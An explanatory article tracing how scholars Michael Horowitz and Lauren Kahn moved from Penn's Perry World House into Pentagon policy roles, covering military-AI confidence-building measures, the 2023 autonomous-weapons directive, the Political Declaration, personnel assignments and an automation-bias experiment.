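# From Perry World House to the US Defense Department: Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn

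## Perry World House and its research on military AI before 2022

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, directs Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy institute. From April 2022 to August 2024, he led the policy office for AI and other new military technologies at the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since 2025). Lauren Kahn, a former research fellow at the institute and his frequent co-author, later worked in the same office on loan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Before joining the department, the two had published proposals for preventing military AI from causing an accidental war. That office helps write US policy on the subject, so their careers are one way to study how academic ideas about military AI reach policymakers.

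### The institute and the Pentagon policy staff

Perry World House opened on Penn's campus in Philadelphia in September 2016. Richard Perry, a Penn alumnus and trustee, and Lisa Perry championed the project. Carnegie Corporation of New York pays for workshops and policy research, and the foundation Open Philanthropy has supported work on forecasting. According to its annual report for 2020–21, *Connect Connecting Connected*, the institute held more than 650 events in its first five years and hosted 78 visiting fellows and scholars. The report lists a small staff of nine people below the leadership, including two research fellows.

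Many of the visitors had held public office or soon would. Visiting fellows included Bonnie Jenkins, who became President Biden's under secretary of state for arms control, and Derek Chollet, who became counselor of the State Department. Perry World House presents this movement in and out of government as part of its purpose, because fellows who return to government take with them the knowledge and relationships they gained at Penn.

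The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Pentagon's policy staff, advises the defense secretary on strategy, planning and international agreements. Papers it drafts can become orders to the armed forces, once the secretary or deputy secretary signs them, or positions that American negotiators take abroad. Nobody has to follow a white paper from Perry World House, but scholars there can publish ideas without clearing them with government departments and discuss them with foreign experts without committing the United States to anything.

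Horowitz had described this trade-off himself in *AI and International Stability* (2021), which he wrote with Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper discusses "Track II" dialogues, which are talks between academics from different countries. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that such talks carry little risk because they bind no government, but can achieve only so much for the same reason. They added that some of the academics might later enter government, where the lessons could help formal negotiations.

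### Horowitz and Kahn at Penn

Horowitz joined Penn in 2007, after a doctorate at Harvard. In his first book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he examines why some armed forces adopt a new way of fighting while others fail to. He attributes the difference partly to money and partly to organization, since a military may be able to afford an innovation but unable to rearrange its units, training and careers around it. He applied the idea to suicide bombing, later studied the spread of precision-guided bombs with Kahn, and has since applied the idea to AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that leadership in technology is "less than half the battle" in turning it into military power, and that the winners are usually those who work out the strategy and doctrine to use it. On this view, a defense ministry's rules for testing, buying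 and using AI matter at least as much as the quality of its algorithms.

Horowitz first worked with the Pentagon's policy staff nine years before his appointment to lead the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which was created in late 2021. According to his CV, he spent 2013 there as an International Affairs Fellow, funded by the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. He then worked as a consultant to the policy staff from 2014 to 2017 and again from 2018 to 2022. Over the same years he rose at Perry World House, from associate director in 2015 to interim director in 2019 and director in 2020. The policy staff had therefore known him for most of a decade when the Pentagon hired him, so his case is weak evidence that a good paper alone can get an outsider appointed.

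Kahn was a senior from Cleveland majoring in international relations when Perry World House published the student profile *Lauren Kahn*. She had become interested in how science and technology affect war. After graduating in 2019, she stayed on as a research fellow and helped launch the *Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Project*, which Horowitz leads. Its researchers study, among other things, what makes the public and security officials willing to adopt new technologies, and whether confidence-building measures between states (exchanges of information, communication channels and shared rules of conduct) could lower the risk of accidental conflict. In January 2020 Horowitz and Kahn published an essay on how little American officials knew about AI. With their colleague Christian Ruhl, they also introduced a *Policy Roundtable* in the Texas National Security Review, a set of essays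 from a colloquium the institute had hosted the previous autumn.

The Defense Department, which later employed Horowitz and Kahn, funded some of this research. Their 2021 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, addressed the incoming administration. In its funding statement, they acknowledge support from the Air Force's research office and the Minerva Research Initiative, the Defense Department's social science program.

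### How unreliable AI could lead to an unwanted war

The Bulletin article was the second of three joint papers on the subject. The first appeared in the journal Orbis in 2020, with Casey Mahoney as third author, and the last in The Washington Quarterly in late 2021. In the last paper, Horowitz and Kahn distinguished three dangers. An accident happens when an AI system malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders or operators use a system inappropriately and make a tense situation worse. The third danger is that uncertainty about how algorithms will behave keeps states from signaling clearly to each other, which makes a conflict neither side wants more likely.

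The report by Horowitz and Scharre, published on the same day as the Bulletin article, explains the mechanism at length, starting with data. Machine learning systems need very large numbers of examples, and for some military tasks these do not exist. For instance, no one has a large record of nuclear attacks on which to train a warning system. A system trained on too few examples, or used in conditions unlike those of its training, may do well in a laboratory and then fail badly in the field.

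Militaries want equipment that works, so they would ordinarily find such faults in testing. But a military that expects its rivals to field AI first has a reason to cut testing short. Horowitz and Scharre worried more about this "race to the bottom" on safety than about an AI "arms race", talk of which they thought overblown because military spending on AI was still modest. They cited the early use of poison gas in the First World War as a possible example of the same pressure.

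In the next step of the argument, the system operates at a disputed border or sea, where rival forces meet in peacetime. A human officer can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and use judgment when something unexpected happens. The autonomous systems of 2021 could only follow their programming, even where it no longer made sense. AI models have since become much better at following general instructions, which weakens this part of the argument. The rest does not depend on how well a system follows instructions. A vehicle that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to turn back, even if governments have just agreed to a cease-fire. If it opens fire, the other side has to guess whether a government meant to send a message or a machine malfunctioned.

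Kahn had written about that guess in October 2020 with Julia Ciocca, the institute's other research fellow. They observed that after a military accident, leaders often blame human error and both sides move on. It is less clear that a government would accept machine error as an explanation.

### Why they did not propose a ban

Horowitz doubted that formal arms control could deal with this. AI is a general-purpose technology, and he said at a CNAS panel in March 2021 that "it's not like we had arms control for electricity." Verification is the harder problem, because inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and one of them may be able to choose its own targets. In CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz mentions that inspectors could plug into a military's systems to see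 what is there, but adds that the political will to allow it "is a different question."

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that banning all military AI is unworkable, but that states could prohibit some uses if they agreed clearly on which ones and could check compliance.

Confidence-building measures require less of states. The United States and the Soviet Union developed them after the Cuban Missile Crisis because both wanted to avoid an unintended war. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) examined the conditions that had produced these early measures and concluded that they would probably fail today unless states adapted them. They still argued for trying, because states cannot be sure how a new weapon changes the unwritten rules of warfare until it has been used in combat, and talking to each other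 may help them learn this sooner and with less harm.

Horowitz and Scharre listed more than a dozen possible measures as ideas for study, not recommendations. They gave the drawbacks of each, which are often serious.

| Measure | What states would do | Drawback that Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Agree on written principles for military AI, binding or not | Disputes over details could sink the talks, and a state that holds back is exposed if others cheat |
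| Openness about testing | Publish how they test military AI, without technical details | Rivals could learn to build more reliable weapons |
| Markings | Show a vehicle's degree of autonomy with paint, lights or radio signals | States could deceive, and observers could misread an honest signal |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of places such as demilitarized zones | Where the risk is highest, staying out may look like giving up a territorial claim |
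| Human control of nuclear launch | Rule out automatic triggers | A state that fears a strike on its leaders may want an automatic response |

Of the ideas in this research, the code of conduct is the most similar to the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in February 2023, while Horowitz was in office.

Within weeks, some of these ideas appeared in the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress had set up. The report, published in March 2021, recommended several confidence-building measures, including a public US commitment that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. At the panel, Horowitz said he was pleased to see some of his and Scharre's recommendations in it, but that neither of them was fully unbiased because both had been consultants to the commission. The overlap shows that they had access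 to the drafters, but not that the drafters would have written something else without them.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement and its AI counterpart

The most detailed proposal is modeled on a Cold War agreement. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly operated close to each other, and a reckless maneuver could have been mistaken for the start of an attack. The two governments began talks in 1967 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment, gave the navies ways to communicate the presence of submarines and the movements of surface ships, and committed both sides to regular consultations. It did not limit how many ships either side could build.

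Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" along the same lines, mainly for aircraft and vessels. States would agree on how their autonomous systems should behave near other forces. They could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents.

Suppose a naval drone loses its link to its operators and heads for another country's patrol boat. Today the boat's captain has to guess whether someone ordered the approach. Under such an agreement, the captain's navy might already know that drones of this type were in the area, the rules might require the drone to keep a certain distance, and officers on both sides could talk while the drone was still approaching. This would partly avoid the verification problem, because the rules apply to the drone's conduct, and the captain could see whether it was keeping its distance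 without knowing anything about its code.

In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it. CNAS (2024) pointed out that this would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Kahn later made her own case for an autonomous incidents agreement in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, an essay for Foreign Affairs. She thought it inevitable that an autonomous system would one day be involved in an accident, and wanted states to have a procedure ready for getting out of the resulting confrontation.

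### Can voluntary rules restrain the unwilling?

The main objection to confidence-building measures is that they restrain only states that already want restraint. There is some historical evidence for this. China and the United States signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. A CNAS (2024) review of past measures found that successful ones were rare.

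Horowitz and Scharre recognized that states may abandon rules that endanger their own forces, and used submarines as an example. For centuries, customary prize law had governed which vessels warships could attack and how they had to treat the crews. Submarines in the First World War had to surface to comply, which left them open to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. Horowitz and Scharre therefore looked for rules that states have their own reasons to keep, as drivers keep to one side of the road. For example, a government might announce that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back. If every government did so and meant it, no autonomous ship would start the shooting. This approach suits states that fear an accident, but works less well for a state that gains from harassing drones precisely because no one is on board.

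At the March 2021 panel, Horowitz also argued that a norm can be worth having even when nobody can verify compliance. His example was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. He conceded that the lack of one may have made violations more likely (the Soviet Union ran a large secret program after joining), but he still considered the norm against biological weapons important. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research agreed, saying that reliable verification was years away and that states should not wait for it before reducing risks.

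There is also some evidence that a rule can limit the damage even when it fails to keep the peace. Border agreements between China and India did not prevent the 2020 clashes in the Himalayas, but the soldiers mostly kept to the agreed practice of not using firearms, which Horowitz and Scharre think probably saved lives. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, other states lack the terms to name and shame an offender without agreed rules. Tom Shugart of CNAS wants the United States and its allies to adopt safety rules for uncrewed systems even if China refuses, as Breaking Defense reported in *Avoiding accidental armageddon*.

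These answers support a modest claim, and Horowitz has not gone beyond it. In 2026, when the autonomous incidents agreement was still a proposal, he wrote that the 1972 agreement it was modeled on had reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly."

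## Horowitz's two Pentagon posts, April 2022 to August 2024

In April 2022 Horowitz took leave from Penn to become the first director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, an appointment Perry World House (2022) announced on April 7, effective immediately. He ran the office until July 2023, when the Defense Department merged it into a larger one, Force Development and Emerging Capabilities (FDEC), and put him in charge as deputy assistant secretary. He left in August 2024. The revision of Directive 3000.09 and the launch of the Political Declaration, the two policies closest to his research, date from his first post.

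### Why the Pentagon created the office and then merged it

Colin Kahl, then under secretary of defense for policy, created the office because policy was not keeping up with technology. The Pentagon's engineers and buyers had tried for years to get new equipment to the troops faster, but decisions about how a new weapon fitted into US strategy, or how to coordinate it with allies, sometimes lagged behind. Horowitz told Garamone (2022), in *Emerging Capabilities Policy Office to Speed Policy Considerations of New Technologies*, that he wanted to keep technology and strategy from developing separately. He reported to Mara Karlin, the assistant secretary for strategy, plans and capabilities, who worked under Kahl.

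The office covered AI and autonomy, lasers and other directed-energy weapons, biotechnology and hypersonic missiles, but did not build or buy any of them. The department's separate Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was responsible for getting the armed forces to use AI. Horowitz described the division of labor in a January 2024 interview, CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). The policy staff led on what the military wanted AI for and how this fitted the National Defense Strategy and the work of other government departments.

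Much of this work turned out to be about the equipment of the future force, which was also the business of the Force Development office. That office handled the policy staff's part in the defense budget and in the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that sets priorities for future spending. The 2023 merger put both jobs under Horowitz. FDEC had three duties:

- force development, which means matching the size, equipment and readiness of the armed forces to the National Defense Strategy
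- emerging capabilities, the work of his first office
- AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

AUKUS is best known for its plan to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but it also covers AI. For example, all three countries fly the same type of patrol aircraft, and their teams were working on an algorithm that would let each process data from the others' sonar buoys.

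The planning guidance let the office influence spending without controlling any money. The Army, Navy and Air Force use the guidance to draft their spending plans for the next five years. Pentagon officials then compare the plans with it and can order changes before the president's budget goes to Congress. If the guidance required the Navy to prepare for more uncrewed ships and the Navy's plan included no money for them, officials could order the Navy to add it. Because the guidance is classified, outsiders cannot trace a particular line of the budget back to Horowitz's office.

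The interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked Horowitz how the department measured up by the standards of his 2010 book on military innovation. Horowitz answered that it was improving but had more work to do. He added that its growing investment in research and experiments with AI was what he would recommend based on his academic work. His research clearly shaped how he judged the department, but his answer is not evidence that the research caused the spending.

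### Was a revision of Directive 3000.09 due anyway?

Directive 3000.09 is the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Scharre, Horowitz's co-author at CNAS, led the group that drafted the first version while working at the Pentagon. It took effect in November 2012. A department rule requires officials to update, reissue or cancel every directive within ten years. Updating it was therefore not Horowitz's decision, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon identifies early focus areas for autonomous weapons policy update* reported in 2022. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the new version on January 25, 2023, about two months after the ten-year deadline.

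The rule set the timing, but the department could have reissued the old text, as it had in 2017 without substantive changes. Horowitz told CSIS that he had wanted to correct two opposite misunderstandings. Outsiders suspected the Pentagon of secretly building killer robots, while some officials believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons. Kahn described the same confusion from outside government in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023). She had been his co-author for years, so her account is not fully independent of his.

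Some of the changes only brought the 2012 text up to date. Since it was written, the department had split its acquisition office in two, adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

### What the directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A weapon is still autonomous even if a person is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

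The directive requires that both kinds of weapon be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This phrase, which dates from 2012, does not require a person to approve each shot, and the directive does not define "appropriate."

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, twice. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development begins, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before the weapon enters service. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

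- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, under the same two conditions
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, went through the new text paragraph by paragraph and found the review largely unchanged. The main differences he identified clarify the process, and some also loosen it.

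| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a review | No clear place to send a request | Requests go to the under secretary for policy, marked for the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No guidance on which changes need a new review | Substantial changes to algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets need one |
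| Supervised defense of bases | The weapon had to be in the same place as people | The weapon can be elsewhere on a network |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | Senior approval needed | Exempt if the targets are equipment |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Waiver in cases of urgent military need | Three senior officials ask the deputy secretary together | Any one of four can ask |

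The new version also set up a working group of officials from across the department, who tell the armed forces whether a weapon needs a review and gather the information for one. Horowitz said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that the group would "put the paper package together" and leave the decision to senior leaders.

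### A drone boat goes through the review

Suppose the Navy wants a drone boat that patrols a stretch of sea, identifies a certain class of enemy missile boat and attacks without human approval. The drone boat is armed, so the directive applies. No operator picks the individual targets, and a class of boat is not a specific group, so the weapon is autonomous. It seeks out targets rather than only defending something, so no exemption applies.

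The Navy can experiment with early prototypes first, because the directive does not cover the science and technology phase. Before formal development, it sends a request to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The three officials then check, among other things, that:

- commanders can exercise judgment over how the boat will use force
- the boat will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off the attack or ask for instructions
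- the design accounts for the risk to others, such as a fishing boat that resembles a target
- the Navy has a plan for realistic tests, including against an enemy who tries to fool the boat
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Years later, before the boat enters service, the officials look at results instead of plans. The Navy has to show that it can correct the software quickly, that the boat passed its tests, that operators understand the controls, and that someone will watch for new faults. Lawyers review the weapon again. If the Navy later wants the boat to attack trucks on shore, the process starts over because the targets are new.

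The boat would be semi-autonomous and exempt from both reviews if an operator pointed it at one particular enemy flotilla. It would also be exempt if it fired only at equipment, in its own defense, with an operator supervising. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary could waive the reviews.

The rule about breaking off an attack addresses one of the dangers Horowitz and Scharre described in 2021, that a drone might lose its radio link and carry on. If the boat could neither keep to its commander's limits nor reach an operator, it would have to stop. The directive does not address their other concern, that a rival might misread what the boat is doing.

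### Critics and the department's replies

Advocates of arms control objected that the directive bans nothing. Horowitz did not dispute this, and told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would encourage commanders and project managers to go ahead, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). The Pentagon probably did not consider this a fault, since Horowitz's office was partly meant to speed up the adoption of new technology.

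Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, criticized the new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. A robot dog carrying supplies in enemy territory could have an autonomous gun without senior approval, because almost any shot there might count as defense. The gun could fire only at equipment, but Breaking Defense pointed out that enemy tanks usually have people inside. Scharre noted that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, unlike the one for bases and crewed ships, is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. The loophole seems real, although an operator still has to supervise the weapon and the ordinary tests and legal reviews still apply.

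Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions line by line. At a briefing for civil society groups on January 30, 2023, its staff asked an unnamed defense official why the new text had dropped a reference to losing "control" of a weapon. The official said the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that judgment remained the requirement. Human Rights Watch replied that nobody had explained what an appropriate level of judgment is. This is probably its best point, because the three senior officials have to apply the phrase and outsiders cannot see how they do so.

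A second, weaker objection came from Human Rights Watch, which feared that a narrower definition of "unintended engagement" would leave out harm to civilians from an attack on a legitimate target. The official said the aim had been to broaden the term. The full definition partly supports that account, because it also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage."

It is also unclear how often the department has used the review. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it. At the 2023 briefing, the official declined to discuss individual weapons.

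### The office's part in Replicator

Hicks announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. Its first goal was to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within 18 to 24 months in response to China's larger forces. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that experts expected Replicator to force decisions about which AI was reliable enough to deploy, including on weapons.

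Horowitz later listed Replicator among the highlights of his time in government, but it was Deputy Secretary Hicks's program. She chose the first goal and put the Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial technology companies, in charge. The policy staff checked that the chosen systems fit the National Defense Strategy and, through its role in planning and budgeting, helped identify what the military needed.

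### The Political Declaration

Three weeks after Hicks signed the directive, the State Department presented the Political Declaration at a summit on military AI in The Hague. Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state and former Perry World House visiting fellow, invited all states to join. The first version had twelve provisions, none of them legally binding. They covered all military uses of AI, from weapons to payroll, while the long-running UN talks deal only with lethal autonomous weapons.

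For months no other state publicly endorsed the declaration. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, saw it as an attempt to undermine one, and a staff member called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years." The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder and called it a positive signal.

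In November 2023, the United States released a revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* with ten provisions. Kahn (2024) explained in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* that the revision merged several of the old provisions and added new material. States should now train people not to trust machines too readily, and should consider how AI could help protect civilians. Endorsers also commit to releasing "appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures and to keep talking to each other.

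The February text had called on states to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version dropped this provision. Kahn noted the omission but gave no reason for it. Perhaps the negotiators thought the clause had little relevance to most of the countries they hoped to attract, which have no nuclear weapons. The United States kept the principle, which was already in the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, and Horowitz said in January 2024 that Washington had invited other nuclear powers to make the same commitment. Kahn suggested a separate agreement among the nuclear powers. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

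Support grew quickly once the revised declaration was ready. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of just over 30 endorsing states on November 1, 2023. The total reached 47 later that month, 51 by early January 2024 and 58 by late November 2024. The endorsing states included Singapore and Malawi as well as close allies such as the United Kingdom, but not China or Russia. China had endorsed the vaguer call to action from the Hague summit. The two countries whose forces are most likely to meet American drones in a crisis therefore had not made even a political commitment to follow the declaration.

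### Where the declaration came from

When Horowitz returned to Penn in August 2024, he said in *Perry World House Q&A* that one inspiration for the declaration was an article he had written with a Penn graduate who was a research fellow at Perry World House. He said the article had grown out of a workshop at the institute (Horowitz, 2024).

He named neither the article nor the co-author. Kahn fits the description, but her involvement is inferred. The article is harder to identify. Only the two joint papers from 2021 have no third author. The introduction to the institute's colloquium essays is linked to an event, which fits well, but it has a third author.

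The declaration resembles these papers more in form than in content. Horowitz and his co-authors had argued for voluntary measures, shared information and continued dialogue, and the declaration has all three. It is a non-binding code of conduct, one of the options he and Scharre had listed. The February version also included human control of nuclear weapons, another of their options. But neither version includes the papers' more original ideas, which were markings for autonomous vehicles, areas off limits to them, and an agreement on incidents at sea and in the air.

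Most of the declaration's wording has a different source. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, write that the provision on bias follows one of the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI. They cite the reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example of the senior oversight the declaration calls for. The provision on switching off systems that behave unexpectedly is also very close to one of the 2020 principles. The declaration's form had a precedent inside government too. American diplomats had proposed a non-binding code of conduct for autonomous weapons at the UN talks in 2021, before Horowitz took office.

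*Rules of Engagement*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, goes much further than he did, saying that the declaration "was written by Michael C. Horowitz" and that he was deputy assistant secretary at the time. The job title is wrong, since in February 2023 he was still director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. He became deputy assistant secretary five months later.

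The claim that Horowitz was the declaration's sole author is also doubtful, though he may well have drafted parts of it. The State Department's arms control bureau issued the document under its own name. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article for the American Society of International Law, describes it as a State Department proposal that took Pentagon and NATO principles to an international audience. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser who helped develop the declaration, credits civilians and military officers in both departments, along with allies. Horowitz himself called it a collaboration across the US government.

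## Kahn's route to the Pentagon and the others who moved

After Perry World House, Kahn studied defense innovation as a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, then became a senior research analyst at CSET. She joined FDEC, Horowitz's former office in the Pentagon, on temporary loan from CSET under a Personnel Act assignment, which allows federal agencies to borrow staff. She later returned to CSET.

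### When Kahn worked at FDEC

It is unclear whether Kahn and Horowitz were ever at the Pentagon at the same time. CSET's staff page still describes Kahn as a policy analyst "currently on assignment" to FDEC. A later biography on LLRX, a law and technology website, puts the post in the past and gives her title as "policy advisor." Neither gives dates.

Other evidence narrows the period. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) still listed the Council as Kahn's employer on June 30, 2023. The program requires at least 90 days in a job before an assignment, so CSET is unlikely to have lent her out before that autumn. Her January 2024 author note in Lawfare listed CSET and no government post. In June 2025 she and Horowitz published an op-ed arguing that the Pentagon's outdated budget process was holding back new technology. CSET's *Fixing the Pentagon's Broken Innovation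 Pipeline* (2025) presented the op-ed as the work of "CSET's Lauren A. Kahn." That label proves little, because people on assignment keep their original employer, but a serving official would be unlikely to publish such criticism.

The assignment therefore probably began in 2024 and ended by mid-2025. Horowitz left in August 2024, so the two overlapped only if she started before then. Short biographies are unreliable on such details. *Michael Horowitz*, a page from WestExec, a consulting firm he advises, dates his service as deputy assistant secretary from 2022, but he reached that rank in July 2023.

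According to LLRX, Kahn worked at FDEC with outside partners on national and international policies and norms for military AI, and with colleagues in the department on turning strategy into budget decisions. If she arrived in 2024, the Pentagon had already revised Directive 3000.09 and the United States had already released the final text of the Political Declaration, so as an official she could have helped to carry them out but not to write them.

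She and Horowitz had also given "two cheers" in Defense One, a military news site, to a reorganization of the Pentagon's data and AI offices. They thought the reorganization could preserve American leadership if it overcame bureaucratic hurdles. By the time she joined FDEC, she also had a master's degree in computer and information technology from Penn.

### How a Personnel Act assignment works

Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act in 1970 mainly to strengthen state and local governments, and in the early years federal agencies sent experts to advise them. Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing by Assignment* that within about five years agencies were also using the act to bring people in. They attribute the later growth of this practice to slow federal hiring and a shortage of scientific and technical staff.

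eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), a federal regulation, sets out the rules. Universities, state, local and tribal governments, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits can take part. An agency has to certify a nonprofit first, but not a university, so the process is simpler for a university center like CSET. The employee, the home institution and the agency sign a written agreement for up to two years, and can extend it for up to two more. After four years in a row, the employee must return to the home institution for at least 12 months. Either the agency or the home institution can end the assignment early, and it ends automatically if the employee leaves the home institution.

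The two institutions negotiate who pays. The agency may cover all, some or none of the cost, and the side that benefits more should normally pay the larger share, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from OPM, the federal government's personnel office. There is no public breakdown of who paid for Kahn's assignment. Assignees have a right to return to their old job or a comparable one, and OPM tells agencies not to offer them permanent positions.

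Assignees must follow most of the ethics rules that bind federal employees. They may not take part in a matter in which they or their home institution have a financial interest, represent others before the government, or disclose confidential information. An analyst on loan from CSET could not, for example, help decide whether the Pentagon should give CSET a grant. But these rules are mainly about money, and they would not stop the same analyst from working on a policy she had recommended in her own research.

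Horowitz took a different route. He was on leave from Penn and appears to have been a political appointee, as most deputy assistant secretaries are. The government employs and pays appointees. They can run an office and manage its staff, but they usually have to leave when the administration changes. A Personnel Act assignee can lead a project and assign work, but cannot give federal employees their annual ratings or discipline them. Assignees may keep their old salary, which can be higher than a government one.

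A third route is an outside fellowship, like the one Horowitz held at the Pentagon in 2013. The sponsor chooses and pays the fellow, so the agency gets an expert at little cost. Horowitz's later appointment suggests that the contacts a fellow makes can matter more than the work done during the year.

### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the program at the Defense Department and three other agencies. Its report, *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), covers fiscal years 2016 to 2020. Assignees from outside government made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian workforce. The agencies vetted candidates for security and conflicts of interest. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lacked complete data, so it could not tell how often the government used the program. GAO recommended that OPM collect better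 data. OPM disagreed, but it agreed to clarify its vague guidance on what assignees may do as supervisors.

Earlier audits had found similar problems. In 2017 the National Science Foundation's inspector general called for better controls on assignees' conflicts of interest, and in 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general found that the agency could not say how many of its employees were on assignment.

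These findings offer little information about FDEC. At the Defense Department, GAO concentrated on the Army and DARPA, the advanced research agency, rather than the Pentagon policy staff. The department-wide figure also combines offices that differ widely. About half of DARPA's staff, for example, are on temporary assignments of this kind, according to Cui and colleagues.

The program became a political issue in January 2023, when Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of it. Politico had reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Cui and colleagues consider the concern about outside money legitimate, but think how serious it is depends on the job. An assignee who runs a division of the Justice Department has far more power than one who analyzes tax data. They recommend more public reporting on senior assignments.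 Kahn was an analyst, so that reform might not have made the dates of her assignment public.

### The automation bias experiment

Horowitz and Kahn's main experiment from this period examined how far people trust advice from a machine. People may rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias, or reject its advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, which is called algorithm aversion.

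Trusting an automated system too much or too little can kill people. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. The batteries' identification equipment had failed, and their operators were used to leaving them on automatic settings. The opposite happened in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

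In 2022, polling firms surveyed 9,000 adults for the original experiment, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers. Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the airplane hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each.

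In most rounds the participants then received advice and could change their answer. In the other rounds they received no advice and had to keep their first answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right.

They expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most, because a little knowledge can make people overconfident. To test this, they scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The results fit the prediction, though the differences were modest:

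| Participant's background in AI | Estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Middling, where the rate peaked | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

Participants were also more willing to change their answers if the adviser had been thoroughly tested, though testing the algorithm made less difference to those with little trust in AI. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

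Accepting good advice is sensible, so changing an answer is not the same as automation bias. The curve is therefore more reliable evidence of who listened to the AI than of who listened too much. The participants were also ordinary adults answering a survey, with no lives at stake.

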